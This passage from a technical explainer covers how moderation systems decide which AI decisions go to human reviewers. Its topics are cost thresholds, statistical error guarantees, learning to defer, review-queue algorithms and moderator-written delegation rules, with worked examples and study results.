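By Chow's rule, a review is cheaper than acting on a decision if the decision's probability of being wrong, *p*, is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error:

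*p* > *C*<sub>review</sub> / *C*<sub>error</sub>

This is Chow's rule. At the prices in the table, a review pays for itself if the decision is more than 10% likely to be wrong, which is true of both bands below 0.98. With no reviews, errors would cost the platform $2,575 a day. The combined cost of reviews and errors would be $1,825 if the platform reviewed 500 posts, $1,625 if it reviewed 2,500, and $5,000 if it reviewed everything. If an error cost only $2.50, a review would pay for itself only when the chance of error was above 20%, so only the 500 least confident decisions would be worth reviewing.

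For yes/no decisions, human review is never worthwhile above a certain cost. The platform can reverse a verdict that is more than 50% likely to be wrong for free, so it never has to accept an error risk above 50%. When both kinds of error cost the same, a review that costs more than half as much as an error is therefore never the best option. In the example of Bachar and colleagues, a review cost 0.64 times as much as an error. They acknowledge that treating costs as fixed is a simplification, because real costs vary with the severity of the harm.

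### One threshold for removing, another for approving

A wrongful removal and a missed violation rarely do equal damage. If *p* is now the probability that a post violates the policy, the three options have these average costs:

- leaving the post up: *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>
- removing it: (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>
- reviewing it: *C*<sub>review</sub>

The platform should leave a post up automatically if *p* is below *C*<sub>review</sub> / *C*<sub>miss</sub>, remove it automatically if *p* is above 1 − *C*<sub>review</sub> / *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>, and send it to a human reviewer otherwise. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) set the cost of a miss at 5, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5. With these costs, the platform leaves up posts with *p* below 0.10, removes those with *p* above 0.50, and sends the rest to reviewers.

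The post about excluding disabled children from public schools has a 0.38 probability of violating the policy. The expected loss is 1.90 for leaving it up, 0.62 for removing it and 0.50 for reviewing it, so it goes to a reviewer. If no reviewer is free, the platform should remove it, even though it is more likely to be acceptable than not. Without reviewers, the cut-off probability for removal is *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> / (*C*<sub>miss</sub> + *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>), or 0.17.

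With these error weights, the model can remove a post at a confidence of 0.50 but needs 0.90 to approve one. A platform that worries more about silencing people could weight a wrongful removal at 5 and a miss at 1, which would reverse the thresholds to 0.90 for removal and 0.50 for approval. *SIRF* (2026), which describes an industrial moderation system, reports "ultra-conservative thresholds" for automatic action to avoid penalising legitimate users.

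The importance of misses relative to false alarms also affects which model to use. Hu compares models by their weighted error per post, (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the base rate and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. At a base rate of 3%, OLMo-2-7B has a lower weighted error than Qwen2.5-32B if both errors count equally (0.11 against 0.18). If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B has the lower weighted error (0.21 against 0.26).

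All of these formulas require calibrated probabilities. The example model flags 755 posts a day and 36% of those flags are correct, so with Yadav's costs the average flag belongs in the review queue. If the model reported 0.95 for those flags, the system would remove all the posts automatically. Even with perfect calibration, the staff could not review all 755 flags a day.

### Filling a fixed number of reviews

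If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the 500 reviews should go to the 500 decisions most likely to be wrong. As with any queue of fixed size, only the order of the posts matters, so the confidence scores need to rank the posts well but don't need to be well calibrated.

Calibration matters again when misses and false alarms have different costs. The benefit of a review is now the expected cost of the best automatic action, which is the smaller of *C*<sub>miss</sub> × *p* and *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> × (1 − *p*). With Yadav's costs, removing a post with a violation probability of 0.60 costs 0.40 on average, while leaving up a post with a probability of 0.10 costs 0.50. The second post should therefore be reviewed first, although the model is far more confident about it. If the second post's true probability were 0.05, leaving it up would cost 0.25, and the first post should be reviewed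 first.

Yadav tested this on 142,658 news-site comments, using a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities, and measured the average cost over all coverages. A random order scored 0.546 and a perfect one 0.417. Ranking by the expected cost of the automatic action scored 0.505. Ranking by how close the corrected probability was to 50% scored 0.554, slightly worse than random. With these costs, removing a post that has a 50% chance of being acceptable has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so reviewing the most uncertain posts gains nothing.

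Using the model's uncorrected confidence worked as well as using the expected cost (0.504), but Yadav attributes this to a coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a probability of 0.50, only about 0.24 of annotators called the comment toxic, which happens to be near the 0.17 cut-off. With other costs or a better calibrated model, the two methods could perform differently. The test also treats the share of annotators who called a comment toxic as the probability of a violation, so an evenly split comment counts as a 50% chance of an error.

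Posts arrive throughout the day, so a platform can't wait until the end of it to rank them. It can set the threshold at the confidence level that 5% of recent decisions fell below, but escalations would then rise with volume, to about 600 on a day with 12,000 posts. A queue sorted by confidence handles busy days better. Reviewers always take the post with the lowest confidence, and posts they don't reach within a set time get the automatic decision.

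A fixed review capacity can also be set at the wrong level. Just above the 0.90 threshold, 12% of decisions are wrong, so one more review costs $0.50 and saves an average of $0.60 in errors. At these costs, the platform should hire more reviewers until they can cover the whole middle band.

### Promising an error rate

A platform that promises a certain error rate first needs to know whether the promise is feasible. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of items that any method must escalate. If the model's overall error rate is μ and the promised limit is α, that share is

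(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the example model, μ is 5.15%. Limiting the error rate of the automatic decisions to 1% requires sending at least 4.2% of posts, or 419 a day, to review. That would be enough only if the model were wrong about all 419. With the example's actual ranking, the error rate falls to about 1% only after 2,500 reviews a day, six times the minimum. Better ranking can bring the number of reviews down to the minimum, but lowering the minimum requires a more accurate model.

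The platform must then prove the error rate from a sample. Suppose that people check 299 automatic decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. The platform can therefore claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the sample contains errors, it has to be larger:

| Errors found | Decisions to check for a limit of 1% | Decisions to check for a limit of 5% |
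|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 153 |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With *k* errors among *m* checked decisions, the upper limit *b* on the error rate solves

Σ C(*m*, *j*) × *b*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *b*)<sup>*m*−*j*</sup> = 0.05, for *j* = 0 to *k*

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *m*. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that the formula holds for the decisions above any threshold fixed in advance.

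In the running example, reviewers found 3 errors among 300 decisions with a confidence above 0.98. The estimated error rate is 1%, but its upper limit is 2.6%, so the platform can promise an error rate below 3% but not below 2%. Even if the true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of 299 decisions would contain no errors only 22% of the time, so a team that expects to prove a limit of 1% needs many more than 299 labels.

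Simpler formulas can require far more checks. With Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1, it would take about 15,000 checks without an error to support the same 1% claim. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial bound for this reason.

### Testing many thresholds on one sample

The binomial bound is valid for one threshold, but a platform wants to try many and keep the one with the highest coverage. If it tests enough of them, one may pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with a binary search. Their method tests the middle of the confidence range, then moves to a lower threshold if the bound is under the limit or a higher one if it is not, and repeats. With 1,000 labels it tests 10 thresholds, so each test can have at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong to keep the chance for the whole search within 5%. Meeting a 1% error limit then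 requires 528 decisions without an error, instead of 299 for a single test.

In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the right label could be missing from a network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time. Within that limit, an older network, VGG-16, could classify 54% of the test images, and the newer ResNet-50 could classify 59%. Both had an actual error rate just under 2%. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) notes that, for medical questions, a weak confidence score reduces the share of cases a model can handle but does not invalidate the bound on its error rate.

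The platform can also test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. To approve any threshold whose error rate is too high, the procedure would first have to pass the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The platform therefore doesn't need a further correction for running several tests. However, the error rate doesn't always rise as the threshold falls, so an unlucky cluster of errors at a high threshold can end the search too early. The guarantee still holds, but the platform reviews more posts than it needs to.

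The simplest method is to choose a threshold using half the labels and test it once on the other half, as one of the procedures in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does. This leaves fewer labels for the final test, but the method is hard to get wrong.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested the step-by-step method on language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. They used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from cheapest to most expensive. If a model was not confident enough, the case went to the next one, and if GPT-4 was not confident enough either, the system gave no answer. "Escalate" here means sending the case to a stronger model, not to a person.

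To estimate confidence, the team showed each model a few judgments by one annotator and asked for its own judgment. They repeated this with examples from up to five annotators and averaged the model's probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the chance that a correct judgment received higher confidence than an incorrect one from 64% to 72%.

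The team set the thresholds on 500 labelled pairs and allowed the guarantee to fail 10% of the time. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table compares their method with two simpler ones that used only GPT-4.

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs with at least 90% agreement | Chats: coverage | Chats: runs with at least 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
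| Threshold equal to the target (0.90 or 0.85) | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest threshold that met the target in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Jung and colleagues | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold that only just meets the target in the sample misses it on new data about half the time. The guarantee fixed this with almost no loss of coverage, although the better confidence signal may be partly responsible. On the chats, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments. The guarantee also held in more than 90% of runs when the team set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others.

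People also found the pairs that the system left unanswered harder. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the rest. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) later achieved higher coverage by evaluating uncertain cases a second way before abstaining.

These are preference judgments with error limits of 10% and 15%, so they are much easier to certify than moderation decisions. With 500 labels and a limit of 1%, a platform that wants 95% confidence could allow at most one error, even if all 500 decisions were above the threshold.

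### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Missed violations fit this description, because a stricter threshold for automatic approval can only reduce the number that stay up. With *n* labelled violations, the platform picks the loosest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

If a platform has a sample of 200 violating posts and wants to miss at most 5%, it can use the conformal method to accept a threshold that lets through 9 of them. The binomial bound would allow only 4. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it limits the miss rate to 5% only on average over all the samples the platform might have drawn, so the threshold from one unlucky sample can miss more than 5%. The binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the particular threshold the platform uses misses at most 5%.

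Few researchers have tested either kind of guarantee on moderation data. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify news-site comments that at least ten people had labelled. The system gives each comment a set of plausible labels and sends it to a moderator if the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic". The target was for the set to include the right label 90% of the time, and on 38,855 test comments it did so between 89.8% and 90.1% of the time. The model had misclassified about 41% of the comments sent to review.

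The 90% covers all comments, including those sent to review, so the accuracy of the automatic decisions can be lower. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so every error falls on a comment that the model decides alone. If 30% of comments went to review, a 10% error rate overall would mean about 14% on the rest. On a platform where 3% of posts are violations, a model could meet the 90% target by approving every post.

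Other tests are further from a platform's needs. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limited the toxicity of chatbot replies but used a classifier in place of human raters. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, used a general language model to block attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract confidential information. So that the method would work without token probabilities, they varied the prompt instead of a threshold and kept only prompts with a proven limit on missed attacks. The limit held on new test items from all four datasets. A platform could use the same approach for user posts, but the guarantee would depend on how the posts were labeled, and people disagree about those labels much more than about labels for attacks.

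### What breaks a guarantee

Every method here assumes that new posts resemble the labelled ones. Kotte took thresholds from one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. With these thresholds, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 14 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result did not help, whatever the size of the adjustments. The tasks were extracting names, answering questions and classifying text. Moving between datasets is a harsher test than moving between chatbots, but a platform that sets its thresholds before an election or a war could face just as large a change in its posts.

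Reusing the test data is a less obvious problem. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, all with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each one at the 5% significance level for a rate below 1%. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one prompt passes. Jawad and colleagues describe two solutions. The first divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of prompts, which must all be written before the test. The second lets an optimiser write new prompts during the search but limits the information it receives about the test data. If a prompt's estimated risk is higher on the training data than on the test data, the optimiser receives only the result that the check succeeded. Each failed check uses up part of a budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out.

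An average error rate can also hide a category in which the model fails completely. If one policy accounts for 6 violations a day and the model misses all of them, its overall error rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. The platform would need a separate limit on the miss rate for that policy. To show that the rate is below 5%, it needs 59 labelled violations with no misses, or 299 to show that it is below 1%. At 6 violations a day, collecting 299 takes 50 days, even if people find every one.

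*Unanimously Wrong* sets and certifies a separate threshold for each group of questions, and a platform could do the same for each policy. If the platform makes ten independent claims, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 40%. To have 95% confidence in all ten, it needs 528 cases without an error for each claim that the error rate is at most 1%.

### Different thresholds for different harms

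A platform that lacks the resources to provide a guarantee for every policy can still set different costs for each one. The costs in this table are invented, and a review always costs 0.5.

| Policy | Cost of a wrongful removal | Cost of a miss | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Harassment | 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| False claims about politics | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
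| Threats of violence | 2 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.75 |

Spam and harassment need different thresholds because a single one would either waste reviewers' time on spam or miss harassment. For example, a post with a 0.30 probability of being harassment goes to a reviewer, while a post with the same probability of being spam stays up.

The threshold for threats is hard to use. To show that fewer than 0.5% of the posts it leaves up are threats, the platform would have to check 598 of those posts and find no threats. It is also hard to choose between a weight of 100 and 1,000 for a miss, and the higher weight would lower the threshold to 0.0005. For harms this severe, some platforms don't rely on the model's confidence and have people review every flagged post. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection (2024)* proposes this for posts about suicide. A moderator, such as a clinical expert, checks the model's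 classification before applying the policy, which in the most serious cases means a report to the authorities.

Reviewing every flag corrects false alarms but doesn't find the threats that the model missed. To find those, the platform also has to flag posts at a much lower probability. If this produces 100 possible threats a day, they will take up a fifth of the 500 reviews, and the thresholds for the other policies will have to be set so that their flags fit in the remaining 400. The platform can hide possible threats until they are reviewed, since wrongly hiding a post for a few hours does much less harm than leaving a threat up.

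## Learned deferral and rules written by moderators

A confidence threshold sends posts to reviewers based only on how likely the model is to be wrong. It treats all human reviews as equally good, as does Chow's rule, which assigns every review the same fixed penalty. But reviewers may be much better than the model on some posts and no better on others. Learning to defer accounts for this by using data about both the model and the reviewers to train the rule that chooses between them. In conditional delegation, people define in advance the kinds of content on which the model may act alone.

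### Which posts benefit most from a person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, set out the objective. For each post *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 0 if the model decides and 1 if a person does. Training then minimizes the loss of the whole system:

Σ [(1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) × model's loss on post *i* + *s<sub>i</sub>* × person's loss on post *i*]

If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, this is the number of errors that the model and the reviewers make together. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewers have the same loss on every post, the objective is equivalent to the older one with a fixed penalty per review. In that case, the best posts to send to reviewers are the ones the model is least confident about, but this may not be true if the reviewers' loss varies between posts.

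Suppose the 10,000 posts in the running example fall into four groups, with these invented error rates:

| Group | Posts | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors on the same posts | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in political arguments | 500 | 200 (40%) | 190 (38%) | 2 |
| Slurs that a group uses about itself | 500 | 125 (25%) | 25 (5%) | 20 |
| Posts in a language few reviewers read well | 500 | 75 (15%) | 150 (30%) | −15 |
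| Everything else | 8,500 | 115 (1.4%) | 85 (1%) | 0.4 |

A well-calibrated confidence threshold would assign all 500 reviews to the political insults, where the model is least sure, reducing the day's errors from 515 to 505. Assigning them to the second group instead would reduce errors to 415, although the model is right more often there. Assigning them to the third group would increase errors to 590.

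*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that a platform with unlimited free reviews makes the fewest errors if a person decides whenever that person is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the platform has only 500 reviews, it should start with the posts where a reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by the most.

### Deferral as an extra answer

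Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers. A moderation model then has three outputs, "leave up", "remove" and "defer", with probabilities that add up to 1. The answer with the highest probability wins. Each training post needs a correct label and a record of what the reviewer decided, and the penalty for the post is:

−ln *p*(correct label) − *m* × ln *p*(defer)

Here *m* is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. When the reviewer was wrong, only the first term counts, so training moves probability to the correct label and away from deferring. When the reviewer was right, training rewards both the correct label and deferring.

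If *h* is the chance that a reviewer is right about a post, the average penalty is lowest when the probability of deferring is *h* / (1 + *h*) and the probability of each verdict is its chance of being correct divided by 1 + *h*. For the post about excluding disabled children from public schools, the chances were 0.62 for leaving it up and 0.38 for removing it. The outputs of an ideally trained model would depend on the reviewers as follows:

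| Reviewers right on such posts | Leave up | Remove | Defer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.44 | A reviewer |
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | The model |

The model's confidence is the same in both rows. The method divides all three figures by 1 + *h*, so comparing the outputs is the same as comparing 0.62 with the reviewers' accuracy.

The two parts can also be trained separately. One model predicts the correct label, another predicts whether the reviewer will be right, and the software compares their confidence. Training them together helps when the classifier is too simple to handle every kind of post, because it can specialize in the posts that reviewers get wrong. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulations with simple linear models, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average when the classifier was set to ignore the cases the simulated expert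 got right. When those cases kept half or all of their weight, joint training only matched separate training.

A platform that puts its policy in a prompt usually doesn't retrain the model, so it can't get this benefit. It can still learn which cases reviewers judge better than the model does.

### Results with simulated reviewers

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on predictions of reoffending and of patients' health. They had trouble obtaining records of real decisions, so they trained other models to simulate the human decision-maker and gave these models extra information. In one test, they also flipped 30% of the simulated decision-maker's decisions about younger defendants in the reoffending data and about men in the health data, which made the simulated decision-maker less accurate overall than the model.

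The learned rule sent fewer cases from the unreliable group to the simulated person and more from the reliable one. It was more accurate than ordinary rejection at every deferral rate. The best combinations also beat both the model and the person working alone, even though the person was weaker than the model. Adapting in this way requires information about the content as well as the model's score, because two cases with the same score can come from different groups.

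Mozannar and Sontag ran a test closer to moderation, with 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Their simulated reviewer's accuracy depended on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English. In one version, the reviewer gave the correct label 75% of the time for these tweets and 90% of the time for the others, and guessed the rest of the time. The classifier alone was right on about 89.5% of tweets. Combined with this reviewer, it reached 92.9% with joint training and 92.4% with separate training. A rule that already knew the reviewer's error rates reached 93.2%, so neither method had much room to improve.

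The small difference between joint and separate training suggests that a platform can train the parts separately without losing much, at least when the reviewer's strengths are as simple as they were in this experiment. It does not show whether learned deferral is better than a plain confidence threshold, because both methods included a model of the reviewer and the experiment did not test a threshold alone.

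The same experiment shows that a combined system can treat groups less equally than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag measured the difference in false alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.449 when the two were combined by separate training, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. This could happen if the classifier is confident in its false alarms on African-American English and decides those cases itself, but sends its false alarms on other tweets to a person who corrects them. A platform therefore has to measure false alarm rates by group for the whole system.

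A further test used photographs and simulated an average annotator from real crowdworkers' labels. Joint training was right on 96.3% of images and separate training on 95.1%, but joint training deferred more than twice as many images (48% versus 21%). Both deferral rates are far above the 5% of posts that the example platform can review.

### Several reviewers with different strengths

Platforms have many reviewers, so they can also choose who gets each post. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a system that gives the classifier and each reviewer a weight for every post, then takes a weighted vote. Training increases the weights of whichever of them are right on similar posts. Because this could send most of the work to the best few reviewers, the team randomly left reviewers out during training.

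They first simulated 20 reviewers on about 25,000 tweets, 15 of them less accurate on African-American English and five less accurate on other tweets. The classifier alone was right 89% of the time, and the combined system was right 92% of the time. A version that minimized error on whichever dialect had the higher error rate reached 98%. Limiting the vote to five participants per tweet barely changed these results, but the classifier was among the five for only about a quarter of the tweets. A well-chosen panel of humans decided the rest, which would be far too expensive for most posts on a large platform.

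Keswani and colleagues then recruited 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 tweets, with about ten workers per tweet. The workers were right 77% of the time on average, but individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. Of the workers, 92 were more accurate on tweets that were not in African-American English, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and 75 were more accurate on tweets that were, by an average of 7.1 points.

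The classifier was right on 78% of these tweets and the combined system on 85%, but a simple majority vote of the workers who labelled each tweet was right on about 87%, without any classifier or learned weights. When the team limited how many workers the system could consult, the system needed around 60 to do as well as the classifier alone. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the small number of past decisions per worker, which makes it hard to learn what each worker is good at. The experiment confirms that reviewers have different strengths but gives little support for assigning each post to one person on this basis.

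Simpler methods need less data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) starts with the model's set of plausible labels for an item. If the set contains more than one label, the method picks the expert who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. Adding a reviewer requires only a record of their labelled decisions, without retraining the model. The method could help when, for example, harassment and hate speech are both plausible labels. For a yes/no decision, every uncertain post has the same two plausible labels, so the method would always choose the reviewer with the best overall record.

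### When the queue fills up

None of these methods accounts for how long a post waits for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, build their model around the review queue. When a post arrives, the system immediately leaves it up or removes it, and also decides whether to add it to the queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the system picks a waiting post for them to check. The reviewer finds out whether the post is harmful and reverses the first decision if it was wrong.

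A wrong decision does damage for as long as it stands. A harmful post that people see for a month matters more than one they forget within an hour, so the expected loss depends on the post's lifetime. If nobody reviews the post, the loss continues for that whole lifetime. Sending it to the queue limits the loss to the time before review, but makes other posts wait longer.

Their algorithm, BACID, weighs these two losses. If both kinds of error do one unit of harm per period, the expected harm per period is simply 1 minus the confidence, and a post joins the queue when:

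β × (1 − confidence) × lifetime ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

The factor β is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of post types and the longest lifetime. With four types and a longest lifetime of 2,500 periods, β is 0.01. A post with a confidence of 0.62 and the longest lifetime scores 9.5, so it joins the queue if at most nine posts of its type are waiting. At a confidence of 0.90, it would join only if at most two were waiting. With a confidence of 0.62 but a lifetime of 250 periods, it would join only an empty queue. The rule works like a confidence threshold that falls as the queue grows and is higher for posts with longer lifetimes.

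Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealized plan that has the same review capacity over short periods but no waiting. They prove that BACID's extra loss per period grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime, so the limit roughly doubles if lifetimes become four times as long. The extra loss from automating everything or reviewing everything can grow in proportion to the lifetime. They also prove that no deterministic rule can always do better than square-root growth.

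In a simulation, the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. BACID stayed close to the ideal plan, while all five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changing numbers of posts and reviewers but not to the queue.

### Labels that arrive only after a review

BACID assumes that the system knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice the system has to learn this from reviews, and only posts that enter the queue get a label. A common solution is to be optimistic and overestimate the benefit of reviewing types with few labels, so that more of them enter the queue, but Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail.

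In one example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the videos have much shorter lifetimes. Text posts fill the queue first, and the system always sends reviewers the type with more posts waiting. With high probability, no reviewer ever sees a video. Without labels, the system's estimate of the videos' harm stays at zero, so it leaves every video up.

Under the improved algorithm, reviewers first take a post from a type that the system hasn't yet learned whether to leave up or remove. Only one post at a time gets this priority. The extra loss from learning then shrinks towards zero over time. In a simulation of the text and video example, the optimistic version reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods, while the improved version soon learned that most of them were harmful. A third version applies what the system learns from one post to similar posts, so it doesn't need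 separate labels for thousands of types.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that a platform should check. One is that reviewers are always right, so the system would send them the political insults from the four-group example, where they are hardly better than the language model. Another is that the system knows each post's lifetime in advance. The guarantees also assume that the typical harm of each type of post never changes. Once the system's uncertainty about a type is low enough, it stops using the priority place to check that type, so the priority place would not reveal a later increase in harm. Lykouris and Weng tested the algorithms only on simulated posts.

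### Rules that limit where the model acts

Moderators on the discussion site Reddit already write rules for a tool called AutoModerator. A typical rule reports or deletes every comment that contains a certain word. A word that is abusive in one comment may be harmless in another, but a fixed rule treats both comments the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with 16 moderators who found that AutoModerator saves work but needs better ways to check its rules. The paper also describes Crossmod, a later tool for Reddit moderators that combines classifiers based on different communities.

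Conditional delegation combines the two approaches. A moderator chooses a word, judging that the model can be trusted on comments that contain it, and the system acts on a comment only if it contains the word and the model classifies it as toxic. When Lai and colleagues used a version of their model to report toxic comments in one Reddit community, its moderators asked them to turn it off because of the false alarms, which gave the researchers a practical reason to look for such limits.

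Their experiment had 240 crowdworkers, six of whom they excluded for failing a simple toxicity test. Half wrote rules for about 23,000 Wikipedia comments and half for about 22,000 Reddit comments. The model, built from two copies of the language model BERT, was trained on 70,000 other Wikipedia comments, so the Reddit comments were outside its training distribution. Its F1 score fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit.

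Raising the confidence threshold did not solve the problem on Reddit. Even when the model flagged only comments it gave at least a 0.93 probability of being toxic, only 58% of the flags were right. A platform in this situation would want another way to decide when to trust the model.

Participants could search for a word, read comments that contained it and add it as a rule. Each had to submit at least ten rules. One group wrote plain keyword rules like AutoModerator's, without a model. The other three groups saw whether the model classified each comment as toxic. Two of those groups also saw which words led the model to classify a comment as toxic, and one of these two also had a list of the 15 words that the model relied on most often. No participant saw the correct labels. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments that their rules caught and lost 10 cents for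 every 100 harmless comments that their rules caught.

Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. They also subtracted the number of harmless comments reported from the number of toxic ones, which rewards rules that cover many comments as well as accurate ones. The results differed between the two sites:

| Comparison | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
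| Delegation and the model alone | Delegation more precise | Delegation more precise |
| Delegation and plain keyword rules | Delegation more precise | Delegation no more precise |
| Toxic minus harmless comments reported | Delegation better than keywords | Delegation no better than keywords |

On Wikipedia, people and the model together did better than either alone. Even an ordinary word like "you" made a good rule, because the model could usually distinguish a personal attack from an innocent use of the word. An AutoModerator rule for "you" would report almost everything. On Reddit, delegation made a poor model more precise, but people did at least as well without it. For some slurs, reporting every comment that contained the word worked very well.

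The list of the model's most common words helped people write rules faster but made some of the rules worse. On Reddit, participants with the list did significantly worse than those who wrote plain keyword rules. The list included a common swear word that was a precise rule on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where people often use it harmlessly. More than half of the participants with the list still chose that word.

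The participants were not moderators and spent only about ten minutes on the rules, so experienced moderators might do better, especially if they had records of past decisions. The contrast between Wikipedia and Reddit may also partly reflect how people swear on each site, not only each site's distance from the training data.

The experiment provides little evidence about missed violations, because the system took no action on comments outside the rules. If delegation rules on the platform with 10,000 posts a day covered 200 of the model's 755 flags, and 180 of those 200 were right, the platform could remove the 200 posts automatically. That would leave 555 flags, 90 of them right, and the 500 available reviews would cover nearly all of these flags. The 30 violations that the model did not flag would stay up.

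### Data, transparency and change

None of these moderation experiments used a current large language model, so they don't show how much either approach would add to one. Bachar and colleagues use current models, but their error predictor learns to predict only whether the model is wrong, not whether a reviewer would do better. They contrast their system with learning to defer because theirs also tries to give a reason for the uncertainty. Outside moderation, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a learning-to-defer framework for allocating questions when language models find answers in a text.

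A platform could still apply the idea without changing its language model. It would keep the existing error predictor, train a second one to predict reviewers' errors, and send reviewers the posts with the largest difference between the two predictions. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls this kind of two-step training staged learning. For conditional delegation, the platform would only need to add moderators' conditions to the software that acts on the model's verdicts.

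The two approaches differ in what they need and how well they cope with change:

| | Learned deferral | Conditional delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Data to start | Model's verdict, reviewer's verdict and a trusted label for each post | Unlabelled posts and the model's verdicts |
| What people can inspect | A trained score | A list of conditions |
| New reviewers | Collect their decisions and perhaps retrain | Keep the rules |
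| New policy | Collect new labels and reviewer decisions | Reread and retest the affected rules |
| New model | Rerun it on the stored posts and retrain | Retest all the rules |

Learned deferral needs a label from a source other than the reviewer being evaluated, since otherwise the reviewer would always appear to be right. The example platform's 500 daily reviews are therefore not enough by themselves, and they cover only posts on which the model had low confidence. The platform would need ordinary reviewers to judge a broader sample, then a panel or an expert to label the same posts.

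This sample doesn't have to be huge if the differences are large. With 100 posts from each group in the four-group example, the platform could measure the reviewers' 20-point advantage on slurs to within about 10 points. It could not tell whether the 2-point advantage on political insults was real, because that estimate could be off by about 14 points. The platform would have to know which groups to compare. A trained predictor can look for them itself, but it needs many more posts.

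Delegation rules take little effort to write, but a platform still needs labels to find out whether they work. If the platform requires the usual 59 checks without an error for a 5% limit on the error rate, a rule that applies to three posts a day would need about 20 days of checks. The platform can send those posts to reviewers until then.

Delegation rules are easier to correct than learned deferral because moderators can read them. If a user complains about a removal, a moderator can see which rule allowed the model to act and delete that rule. With learned deferral, the moderator would see only that the system predicted the model would do at least as well as a person. Lai and colleagues point out that readable rules can still be unfair, because they may reflect their writers' prejudices.

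Changes in staff are a bigger problem for learned deferral. If the only reviewers who understand a certain dialect leave, a rule trained on their decisions will keep sending posts in that dialect to people who may do worse than the model. Keswani and colleagues suggest training on areas of expertise instead of individuals, so that a new reviewer can take over an existing area. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people often make similar mistakes. Either approach would reduce the need to retrain, but the platform would have to check that new reviewers have similar strengths and weaknesses to the old ones.

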